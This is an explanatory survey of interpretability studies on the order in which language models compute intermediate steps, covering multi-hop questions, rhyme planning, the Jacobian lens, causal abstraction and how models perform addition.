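Liu and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that needs no trained probe. It inserts the vector from one token and layer into a different prompt. This prompt gives a few names with descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends with a placeholder that the inserted vector replaces. The model then continues the text. If the vector came from the word "Dallas" and the continuation mentions Texas, Texas counts as readable at that token and layer. They did this three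 times per question at every layer, both at the last token of the subject and at the last token of the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each item was readable.

The table gives the average earliest layers for questions where the model answered both the full question and each separate step correctly.

| Model | Steps | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the end of the question |
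|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In the last row, the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. For example, Matagorda Bay would be readable at the end of the question before Texas was readable at "Dallas". The averages for two-step questions show no inversion in either model. The average for GPT-J's four-step questions shows none either, but it is based on only 42 questions.

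Individual questions vary more than the averages show. Liu and colleagues also counted individual questions for Llama 3, using only those where both items were readable at some layer. The answer became readable at an earlier layer than the other item in 37.2 per cent of 258 two-step questions, 46.0 per cent of 185 three-step questions and 69.8 per cent of 116 four-step questions. This inversion was therefore common even with two steps, and more common with three or four.

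In Llama 3, the three bridge entities in four-step questions became readable at the question's last token at average layers of 19.43, 13.18 and 6.08, and the answer at 4.24, the exact reverse of the logical order. The model did not necessarily work backwards, because the bridge entities may already have been available at earlier tokens and reached the last token late, when the model no longer needed them.

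Some of the early readings may also be accidents. Vectors from early layers can make Patchscopes produce random text, which often mentions well-known countries and cities. The measure takes the earliest match, so one chance mention is enough to produce an early reading. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90 per cent of continuations least similar to the question, once across the whole data set and once for each question separately. The answer still came first on Llama 3's four-step questions, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 in the first version and 0.78 in the second. The increase with the number of steps is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap.

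### Recall first, select later

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by supposing that the model retrieves many facts at once and chooses among them later. In their account, feedforward modules in early layers recall items related to the question, both at the subject and at later tokens, where more of the question is available as context. Attention in later layers then extracts the answer. The words "bay", "river" and "Dallas" together might bring up Matagorda Bay before the model has identified the river.

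They express this as a sum over possible routes π from the question *x* to the answer:

*P*(answer | *x*) = Σ *P*(π | *x*) × *P*(answer | π, *x*).

On this account, a model can reach an answer by going through every bridge entity or by recalling the answer directly. If it takes the first route with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the routes give the right answer 90 and 50 per cent of the time respectively, its overall accuracy is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.74. Any system with several routes fits this formula, so support for the account has to come from experiments.

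Liu and colleagues tested whether the early information affects the answer. They ran each question normally and again with noise added to the subject, then copied single internal states from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, replacing early states at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing states at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, replacing those early states had much less effect than replacing states at the subject. The evidence for direct recall is strongest in GPT-J, but the inversion in the averages is clearest in Llama 3, where those early states seem to matter least.

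### What readability implies about order

Information can be present and in use where a probe can't read it, so the inversion doesn't rule out the step-by-step route for the early answer. It would if information were present only where a probe could read it. Anything that Llama 3 computes at "Dallas" in layer 6 can reach the end of the question only in layer 7 or later, too late to help produce an answer that was already there in layer 4.

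*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found something close to this in transformers that count the objects in a picture. These models divide the picture into patches and collect the result in a separate summary token. In the middle layers, patches containing objects influenced the model's answer, but probes read the count from them poorly. A standard probe can miss even a digit that a language model has copied into its internal state. Similarly, Llama 3 might represent Texas at layer 2 in a form that later layers can use but that does not make the model write "Texas" when Patchscopes inserts it into another prompt. The model would then have computed Texas before the answer, even though the answer became readable first.

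Information can also be readable without being used. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on strings of nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, how far apart two positions were in the nested structure, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Removing the first two from the internal states made almost no difference to performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next destroyed it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model gave a wrong answer, a probe on the last layer could still identify the right one 73.9 per cent of the time in one condition, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

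An early trace of Matagorda Bay could likewise be an association with no effect, while the model derives the answer again in later layers through Texas and Austin. This would also explain the inversion without a reversed computation, and it fits the weak effect of Llama 3's early states at the end of the question.

A third possibility is that the model doesn't use the early answer until later. In the counting models, the summary token contained a fairly accurate count by the middle layers, though attention may still have been adding to it. Llama 3 might similarly hold several candidate answers from layer 4 onward and choose one after it has found Texas. The choice would then depend on Texas, as the textbook order requires. But a delay in using the answer cannot explain how it appeared so early, so the model would still need a direct route from the question to the candidates. This explanation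 is close to Liu and colleagues' account.

These gaps weaken the evidence for orderly sequences just as much, since coreference may become readable after grammatical structure in BERT without depending on it. To find out whether a model relies on something, researchers have to remove or change it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applied this test to a probe that detects whether Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true or a false statement. The researchers split the model's internal states into separate features, then ranked them once by importance to the probe and once by influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing features important on both rankings changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for features important only to the probe and 1 per cent for random ones. Similarly, to learn whether a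 model needs Texas to get from Dallas to Austin, researchers have to replace the model's internal representation of Texas and check whether the answer changes.

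## Inferring order by changing internal states

In an *intervention*, researchers change one of a model's internal states and measure the effects on later steps or on the output. For example, they might replace the model's representation of Texas partway through a run.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Suppose a small network has learned to compute (*x* + *y*) × *z*. A researcher suspects that it first finds the sum *A* = *x* + *y* and then the product *B* = *A* × *z*. She runs it on (1 + 2) × 4 and gets 12. She then runs it on (2 + 5) × 6, gets 42, and saves the internal state that she thinks holds the sum, which should be 7. Finally, she runs the first problem again, replaces the state at the same point with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish.

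| What the copied state holds | Output of the third run |
|---|---|
| The sum | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| The finished product | 42 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 12 |

The first and third runs differ only in the overwritten state and its effects, so any change in the output must have come through that state. An output of 28 is especially informative because it answers neither problem, so later layers must have multiplied the 7 from the second problem by the 4 from the first. *B* therefore depends on *A*, and the network computes the sum before the product.

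Atticus Geiger and colleagues built a general test on this idea in 2021. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's internal state, and changing that part affects the output just as changing the variable would. Researchers measure the match over many pairs of inputs:

interchange accuracy = pairs where the network gives the output the algorithm predicts after the swap ÷ all pairs tested.

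If the network gives the predicted answer for 900 of 1,000 pairs, the interchange accuracy is 0.9. The test must use pairs where the swap should change the answer, since otherwise a network that doesn't use the swapped state would also score well.

A successful swap shows that later layers can use the sum, though they may have other ways to reach the answer. An unsuccessful swap is harder to interpret because the researcher may have overwritten the wrong state or only one of several copies.

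### Dallas, Texas and a shortcut

In a language model, a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so it is hard to know which numbers represent Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by studying a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, which trains a more interpretable component to approximate the model's feedforward modules. This component consists of *features*, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The Haiku version has 30 million features. For each prompt, the stand-in uses the original model's attention patterns and adds error terms to make up the remaining difference between the two.

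The researchers then trace which features raise the activity of which others, producing an *attribution graph*. They prune the graph to its most influential parts and simplify it by grouping similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has two branches. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. In the other, "capital" features activate features that push the model to name a capital. Both branches raise the probability of "Austin".

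A graph of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a version of the question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

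The two rules for the Dallas question are therefore right that Haiku uses Texas to get to Austin. But identifying Texas and preparing to name a capital don't depend on each other, so they have no order between them, although both come before the answer they jointly produce.

The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. The swap to California was strong enough to override this shortcut, but it does not show how much the shortcut contributes without the swap. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. For example, when Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, one route leads from Jordan to basketball, and another promotes sports in general because the prompt contains the word "sport".

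Their study of antonyms shows how separate such parts can be. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and could change the operation, the word or the output language without disturbing the other two. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages. However, this required about four times the features' normal activity, which put the model in a state it would not reach by itself. A successful swap of this kind is therefore better evidence of what the later layers can do with a strong signal than of what they do with an ordinary one.

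The method also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The graphs don't show why attention goes where it does, and in the antonym case one of the crucial steps worked by redirecting attention. Some of the follow-up tests are not fully independent of the graphs, because the researchers hold the layers before a chosen point fixed while they intervene, which guarantees that some effects on features in those layers agree with the graph. They regard changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento", as the most important check.

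### A rhyme chosen before the line

A rhyming couplet raises the same question about order across tokens that the Dallas example raised across layers. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model did not wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme.

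The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the original second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

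The features also affected the words in between. In the carrot poem, "rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like". Suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a different transition that suited "habit". So although "like" comes before "rabbit" in the text, the model's choice of "like" depended on an existing representation of "rabbit". Inferring the order of the choices from the order of the words would reverse this dependence.

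Since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, the model may have had both as candidates and settled on one later. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the stand-in may have lacked features for the planned words.

### The Jacobian lens

The work on Haiku required training millions of features and labelling groups of them by hand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate steps in later Claude models with the *Jacobian lens*, a tool that takes less work. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in a layer's vectors that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

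The tool measures what happens at the end of the model after a tiny change in the middle. If *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and token *t*, then

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) ÷ ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table showing how much each number in the final vector at token *t*′ changes for a small change in each number at layer ℓ. The average covers all starting tokens, all tokens *t*′ from *t* onward, and 1,000 varied prompts. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's own last step, which turns final vectors into scores for tokens. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

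The researchers use the term *J-space* for the set of all vectors formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these word directions, typically no more than 25. The part of a model's internal state in the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in that state.

The lens also makes swaps simple. Suppose a vector *h* contains an amount *a* of the direction *s* for "spider" and an amount *b* of the direction *t* for "ant". Exchanging the amounts gives

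new *h* = *h* + (*b* − *a*)*s* + (*a* − *b*)*t*,

and leaves everything else in the vector as it was.

The lens, like a probe, can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also swapped internal representations to see whether the answer changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude silently picked a sport and the lens showed "soccer" just before it answered. Replacing the representation of "soccer" with that of "rugby" made Claude answer "rugby", so the representation that the lens picked up influenced the answer.

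### Steps that the model does not write down

Completing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires a bridge entity, the spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the bridge entity produced the answer that matched the new entity 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

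Another possible explanation for these successes is that the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. If the spider swap had worked only by changing the answer directly, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the bridge entity took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier. This is evidence that the model represents the spider before the number of legs, at least on the questions where the swaps succeeded, since the comparison included only those.

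The researchers also checked whether the lens had found the part of the state that matters. For 90 two-step questions, they identified the bridge entity in another way, by averaging internal states over prompts that implied the same entity through different clues. They then split each average into parts inside and outside the J-space and swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
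|---|---|
| Single word directions from the lens | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the entity's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in these averages, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the part outside works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

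A problem with two unstated steps gives the clearest evidence of order. Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires calculating 21 and then 42. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. All three numbers rose together in the readout until they separated around layer 71. Then 21 ranked first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

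Since all three numbers had risen together, the readout alone leaves some doubt about which the model used first. The researchers therefore changed each number, one layer at a time. To turn 21 into another value, they added the average difference between the model's internal states on problems with that value and on problems with 21. This changed the answer around layer 71 but had no effect at earlier or later layers. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. The failures at later layers are as informative as the successes, since changing 21 should have no effect once the model has used it to compute 42.

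Sonnet 4.5 didn't quite follow the written expression when it solved the same problem. The lens showed a direction for "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model had apparently combined the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single operation before applying it. The lens showed the first sum, 21, already computed, and changing the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to have added them outside the J-space.

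Liu and colleagues found a layer-order inversion in Llama 3, where the answer to a four-step question often became readable before the first bridge entity. This may not conflict with the orderly sequences described above, because the early answers in Llama 3 appeared around layer 4 of 32, and the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it. The results also depend on the tool. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, an older method trained to predict the model's output from each layer, tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the final answer.

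### What the lens misses

In some tasks, a model uses information that the lens can detect, but not through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, although the lens had shown "Spanish" in that task too.

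In other tasks, the model used information that the lens did not show. For example, it could keep the lines of a passage to roughly the right width, which requires some measure of each line's length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length, and swapping them changed the model's answer. A sequence of readouts can therefore omit steps the model carries out, especially in tasks it performs routinely.

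The swaps often failed even for questions about a single fact. The researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital or language is. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. In successful trials, changing "France" to "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent. This showed the kind of shared state that Evans required of a speaker who understands "Anna" in ten different sentences. Most failures occurred when the original item was only weakly present in the readout. Each direction also corresponds to a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

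Anthropic developed the lens and tested it on its own models, so outside checks are valuable. The company invited several researchers to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, reported replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some space of this kind, but suspected that some of the finer claims about its structure have other explanations or won't hold for other models.

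The title's "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised brain processes share information through a central channel of limited capacity. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, note that the brain sustains this channel through loops, which a forward pass lacks. They suggest that successive layers could partly play the role of time, and give the step-by-step arithmetic as an example. Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that some internal states are especially available for reasoning and report, but are not convinced that these form a single unified stream. This matters for the order of computation because in a unified stream each state would influence what enters next, so the readouts would follow one line of reasoning. If several mechanisms work independently, the lens may list their results together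 even though they have no order between them.

### Sentence structure

Swaps could in principle also show whether a model builds sentences in the order of one of the parsers for "dogs bark". The Jacobian lens is probably the wrong tool for this. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions from Sonnet 4.5, its judgments of whether sentences are acceptable hardly changed, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

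Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller instead used features to study garden-path sentences, which lead readers toward an interpretation that later words rule out. After "While Anna dressed the baby", a comma fits the reading in which Anna dresses the baby, and "played" fits the one in which the baby is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for features that determine which kind of continuation a model gives higher probability. Many of these features concerned grammatical structure, but some reflected heuristics unrelated to syntax. Most of the active features supported one reading, while some supported the other at the same time.

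This finding counts against a parser that commits to one reading and goes back only when that reading fails. But top-down, bottom-up and left-corner parsers can all keep several readings open, so the finding concerns the number of structures and doesn't identify the order in which a model builds their parts. To distinguish a bottom-up parser from the other two, a researcher would have to find a state at "dogs" that stands for an unfinished sentence, change it, and show that the model then treats "bark" differently.

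### Different algorithms that pass the same test

The test for causal abstraction has a more basic weakness, because two algorithms with opposite orders can both pass it. For example, the network that computes (*x* + *y*) × *z* adds first, but a second researcher believes that it multiplies first, finding *P* = *x* × *z* and *Q* = *y* × *z* and then adding them. She examines an early layer, where the state still contains *x*, *y* and *z* separately, and chooses a rule that computes *P* from that state by multiplying *x* by *z*.

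She then tests her theory on the same two problems. In (2 + 5) × 6, *P* is 12, and she gives *P* this value in (1 + 2) × 4. Her rule has to turn the new *P* back into an internal state, so it finds the *x* that gives 12 when multiplied by 4, and writes 3. The network then runs as usual and computes (3 + 2) × 4 = 20. Her algorithm also predicts *P* + *Q* = 12 + 8 = 20, so the test succeeds. It will succeed for any other pair of problems as long as *z* isn't zero, even though *x* × *z* is computed only by her rule and never by the network.

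In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use arbitrarily complex rules to match variables to internal states. They also demonstrated this on untrained language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The models could not do the task, but with sufficiently flexible rules the interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent.

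In the same year, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem without such powerful rules. They studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

One reply is to allow only simple rules, such as the weighted sums that linear probes use. If the state holds *x*, *y* and *z* only as separate numbers, no weighted sum gives *x* × *z*, so the second researcher's test would fail. This reply helps defend the experiments on Claude, because a swap with the Jacobian lens changes a vector along two directions that the researchers calculated beforehand from unrelated prompts. That leaves little room for the rule to perform the computation instead of the model. But the definition of causal abstraction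 doesn't require linear rules, and a model may hold some information in a form that linear rules can't capture. Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a network does. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer, but it doesn't help find the order of computation, because one of the two accounts of the small network adds first and the other adds last.

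A better response is to test at more than one layer. Once the small network has replaced 1 and 2 with their sum, no rule can recover *x* × *z*, because 0 and 3 have the same sum but give a different product. The multiply-first account therefore fails at that layer, while the add-first account still passes. It is harder to separate the two accounts this way in a transformer, because shortcut connections and attention can keep earlier information available. The proof by Sutter and colleagues assumes that every layer retains enough information to identify the input.

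Researchers can still look for internal changes that would have different effects under rival accounts of the order. A model could solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by adding first, which gives 21, then 42, then 49, or by multiplying first, which gives 8 and 34, then 42, then 49. Only the first route produces 21. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 21 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5's internal state, the probability of 133 rose substantially, as expected if the model doubles the sum and adds 7. When they replaced 42 with 63 instead, the probability of 70 rose, since only the 7 remained to be added. A model that only multiplied first would have no 21 to replace. Sonnet 4.5 might still use both routes at once, because most of the influence on its answer passed through parts of its internal state that the researchers could not name using the lens.

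## How models add and how they say they add

Addition is a useful test case because almost everyone learns the same rule at school, researchers have traced how several models add, and anyone can ask a model how it got its answer. To add 36 and 59, a schoolchild starts with the ones, because they may produce a carry that changes the tens digit. The child adds 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and gets 95.

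Language models write from left to right. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, two open models that use one token per digit, write the 9 in 95 before the 5, so they must account for the carry before they write the ones digit. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it produces both digits of 95 at once, in one forward pass.

A model can often determine a carry without working through the columns from right to left, as taught in school. A column always produces a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, and never does if they add up to 8 or less. The carry depends on the next column to the right only when the digits add up to 9.

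### Small models trained only to add

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. They replaced parts of its internal state with average values to see which parts the answer depended on. The answer didn't depend on anything the model computed before the equals sign. The model worked from the highest digit of the answer to the lowest, computing each digit one token before writing it.

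For a digit in the middle of the answer, three attention heads work on three neighbouring columns at once. The first adds the two digits in the column itself, without any carry. The second checks whether the digits in the column to the right produce a carry or add up to exactly 9, and the third checks whether the column beyond that produces a carry. The feedforward module combines the results. Quirke and Barez think it has memorised the right digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations, though they did not confirm this by experiment. The model works through the columns from left to right, the opposite of the order children learn in school.

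The heads reach only two columns to the right, so the model can solve 45 + 55 = 100 but is unreliable on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through more columns. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) puts the model's error rate at about 1 per cent and reports that adding a second layer and training more on rare cases raised accuracy above 99.999 per cent.

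The two-layer models resolve all the carries before they write the first digit. They classify each column as a certain carry, a possible carry (a sum of 9) or no carry, and then determine which of the possible carries occur. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the ones column adds up to 10 and every other column adds up to 9, so whether the tens column carries depends on the ones column, whether the hundreds column carries depends on the tens column, and so on up to the first digit of the answer. This dependence runs from right to left, as in the schoolbook method.

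The classifications don't depend on one another, and the models don't make them from right to left. A six-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped classified the thousands column one token before the ones column, and the two highest columns last. All fifteen of their two-layer addition models contained the steps of the same algorithm. However, the researchers searched for steps they had specified beforehand, so a different algorithm might also have passed the search.

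In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) studied two-layer models that read a whole addition problem and output all three digits of the answer at once. The first layer mostly adds the digits in every column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns need a carry, and the feedforward module adds the 1. Given 36 + 59, such a model would add both columns at once, getting 8 and 15, then determine that the tens column needs a carry, and then change the 8 to a 9.

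When Kruthoff disabled the last feedforward module, at most 14 per cent of the digits that needed a carry were still right, and nearly all the others were off by exactly 1. At least 89 per cent of the digits that needed no carry stayed right, so the model must have added the columns before the carries. This order keeps the one dependence that the schoolbook rule requires, but the model completes each stage for all the columns instead of finishing one column before starting the next. Kruthoff found the same arrangement in small text-generating models, but calls the evidence from three 7-billion-parameter language models only suggestive.

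### Numbers on circles

Columns matter less to a model that reads 36 as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three such models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's vector for a number *a* contains a combination of

*a*, cos(2π*a* ÷ *T*) and sin(2π*a* ÷ *T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

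Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and the term *a* stretches the circles into a helix. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9. Turning the hand six steps and then nine brings it to 15, which is the same position as 5. On the circle with period 100, the same procedure gives 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by adding these angles, a method that researchers call the Clock algorithm. It needs no carry, because the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the circle with period 100 gives the approximate size.

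Researchers tested the helix by changing the first number in a sum, then replacing GPT-J's vector for the new number with the fitted helix's vector for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points. Inserting the full original vector raised it by 8.3, and a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.1. So the helix contains most of the information about the number that the model uses.

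GPT-J adds in stages across its layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token. Feedforward modules in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operations that combine two helices into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but their evidence does not show the order in which the model would multiply and subtract.

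### Six months after August

The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1-8B than in the other two models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama in more detail with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does this rather than moving six steps around a circle, even though it represents the months on one.

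Evidence for the intermediate 14 comes from copying part of Llama's internal state from a month question into an ordinary sum. Llama then answered with the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never with a month. When the answer to the month question was March, Llama gave 3 or 15, depending on the numbers involved. A model that had moved directly around a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished 3 from 15. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made Llama answer "February".

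The order across layers also fits. Replacing the starting month just before the feedforward module in layer 18 changed the answer as predicted more than 95 per cent of the time. Replacing it just after that module had a success rate about 80 percentage points lower, because the model had already used the month to compute the sum. Probes could not reliably find the answer's place on the circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

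Llama sometimes added correctly but then failed to convert the total into a month. Among month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal state into an ordinary sum produced the right total (here 30) 63 per cent of the time. An observer who saw only the wrong month could not tell which step had failed.

The addition itself is largely parallel. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer-18 module, do most of the work. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas disabling all the others in the module left it at 86 per cent. The neurons form groups, each of which finds the remainder of the sum for one period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study for general readers by the company behind much of the work, describes these as small addition problems that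 the model solves at the same time. For 36 + 59, they would be:

| Period | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other rows are useful even with the last one, because 94, 95 and 96 lie close together on a circle of 100 and the smaller circles help to separate them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons for period 2, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. No row depends on another, so there is no fact about whether Llama finds the last digit before the approximate size.

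The researchers could also change the month by moving the sum to a new position on all the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles about tenfold. Goodfire acknowledges that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The copying experiments did not need this enlargement, so they are better evidence that Llama finds the sum before the month.

### One algorithm or many shortcuts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, argues instead that language models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes "5", "05" and "005", and the study classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6. No single neuron has to determine the whole answer, as long as the neurons' combined effect gives the right number the highest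 score.

The heuristics study conflicts with the Clock, because Kantamneni and Tegmark chose their three models to match the ones in that study. It doesn't conflict with the studies of small models, which learned only arithmetic and read numbers digit by digit. A model that uses the Clock represents the sum before it selects an answer, whereas in a model that uses only heuristics, neurons could respond to 36 and 59 and promote 95 without first representing the sum.

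The month questions are evidence that Llama 3.1-8B computes an intermediate sum, since a state copied from one of them made the model answer "14" in an unrelated addition. Some of the remaining disagreement is about description, because a neuron that responds to every sum with a certain remainder could be called either a heuristic or part of the Clock. The neuron for results between 4 and 6 might also get its input from a sum that earlier layers computed. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

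### What carrying errors show

A model's errors can provide evidence about the order of its computation even when researchers don't look inside it. The schoolbook method adds 445 + 556 from right to left. The ones give 5 + 6 = 11, so the ones digit is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens and hundreds each give 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so both digits are 0, each with a carry of 1. The last carry becomes the first digit of 1001.

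A model that writes a sum digit by digit has to start with the leftmost digit. In both 445 + 556 = 1001 and 445 + 554 = 999, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry. A model that looks only one column ahead cannot tell whether to start with 1 or 9.

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that language models look ahead in this limited way. If the digits in the next column add up to *t*, the carry from that column is either ⌊*t* ÷ 10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + 1) ÷ 10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The two values differ only when *t* is 9, and then the model has to guess. The researchers tested this on five sets of 100 sums with three-digit answers. The table gives the share of sums with fully correct answers.

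| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, with a carry from the ones | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 94% |
| Tens add up to 9, with no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 80% |

Both models had trouble only where the tens add up to 9. The last row is the most informative because 256 + 142 involves no carry, so it should be one of the easiest sums for anyone who works from right to left. It could be harder for a model that has to produce the hundreds digit first, because when the tens add up to 9, that digit depends on whether the units carry.

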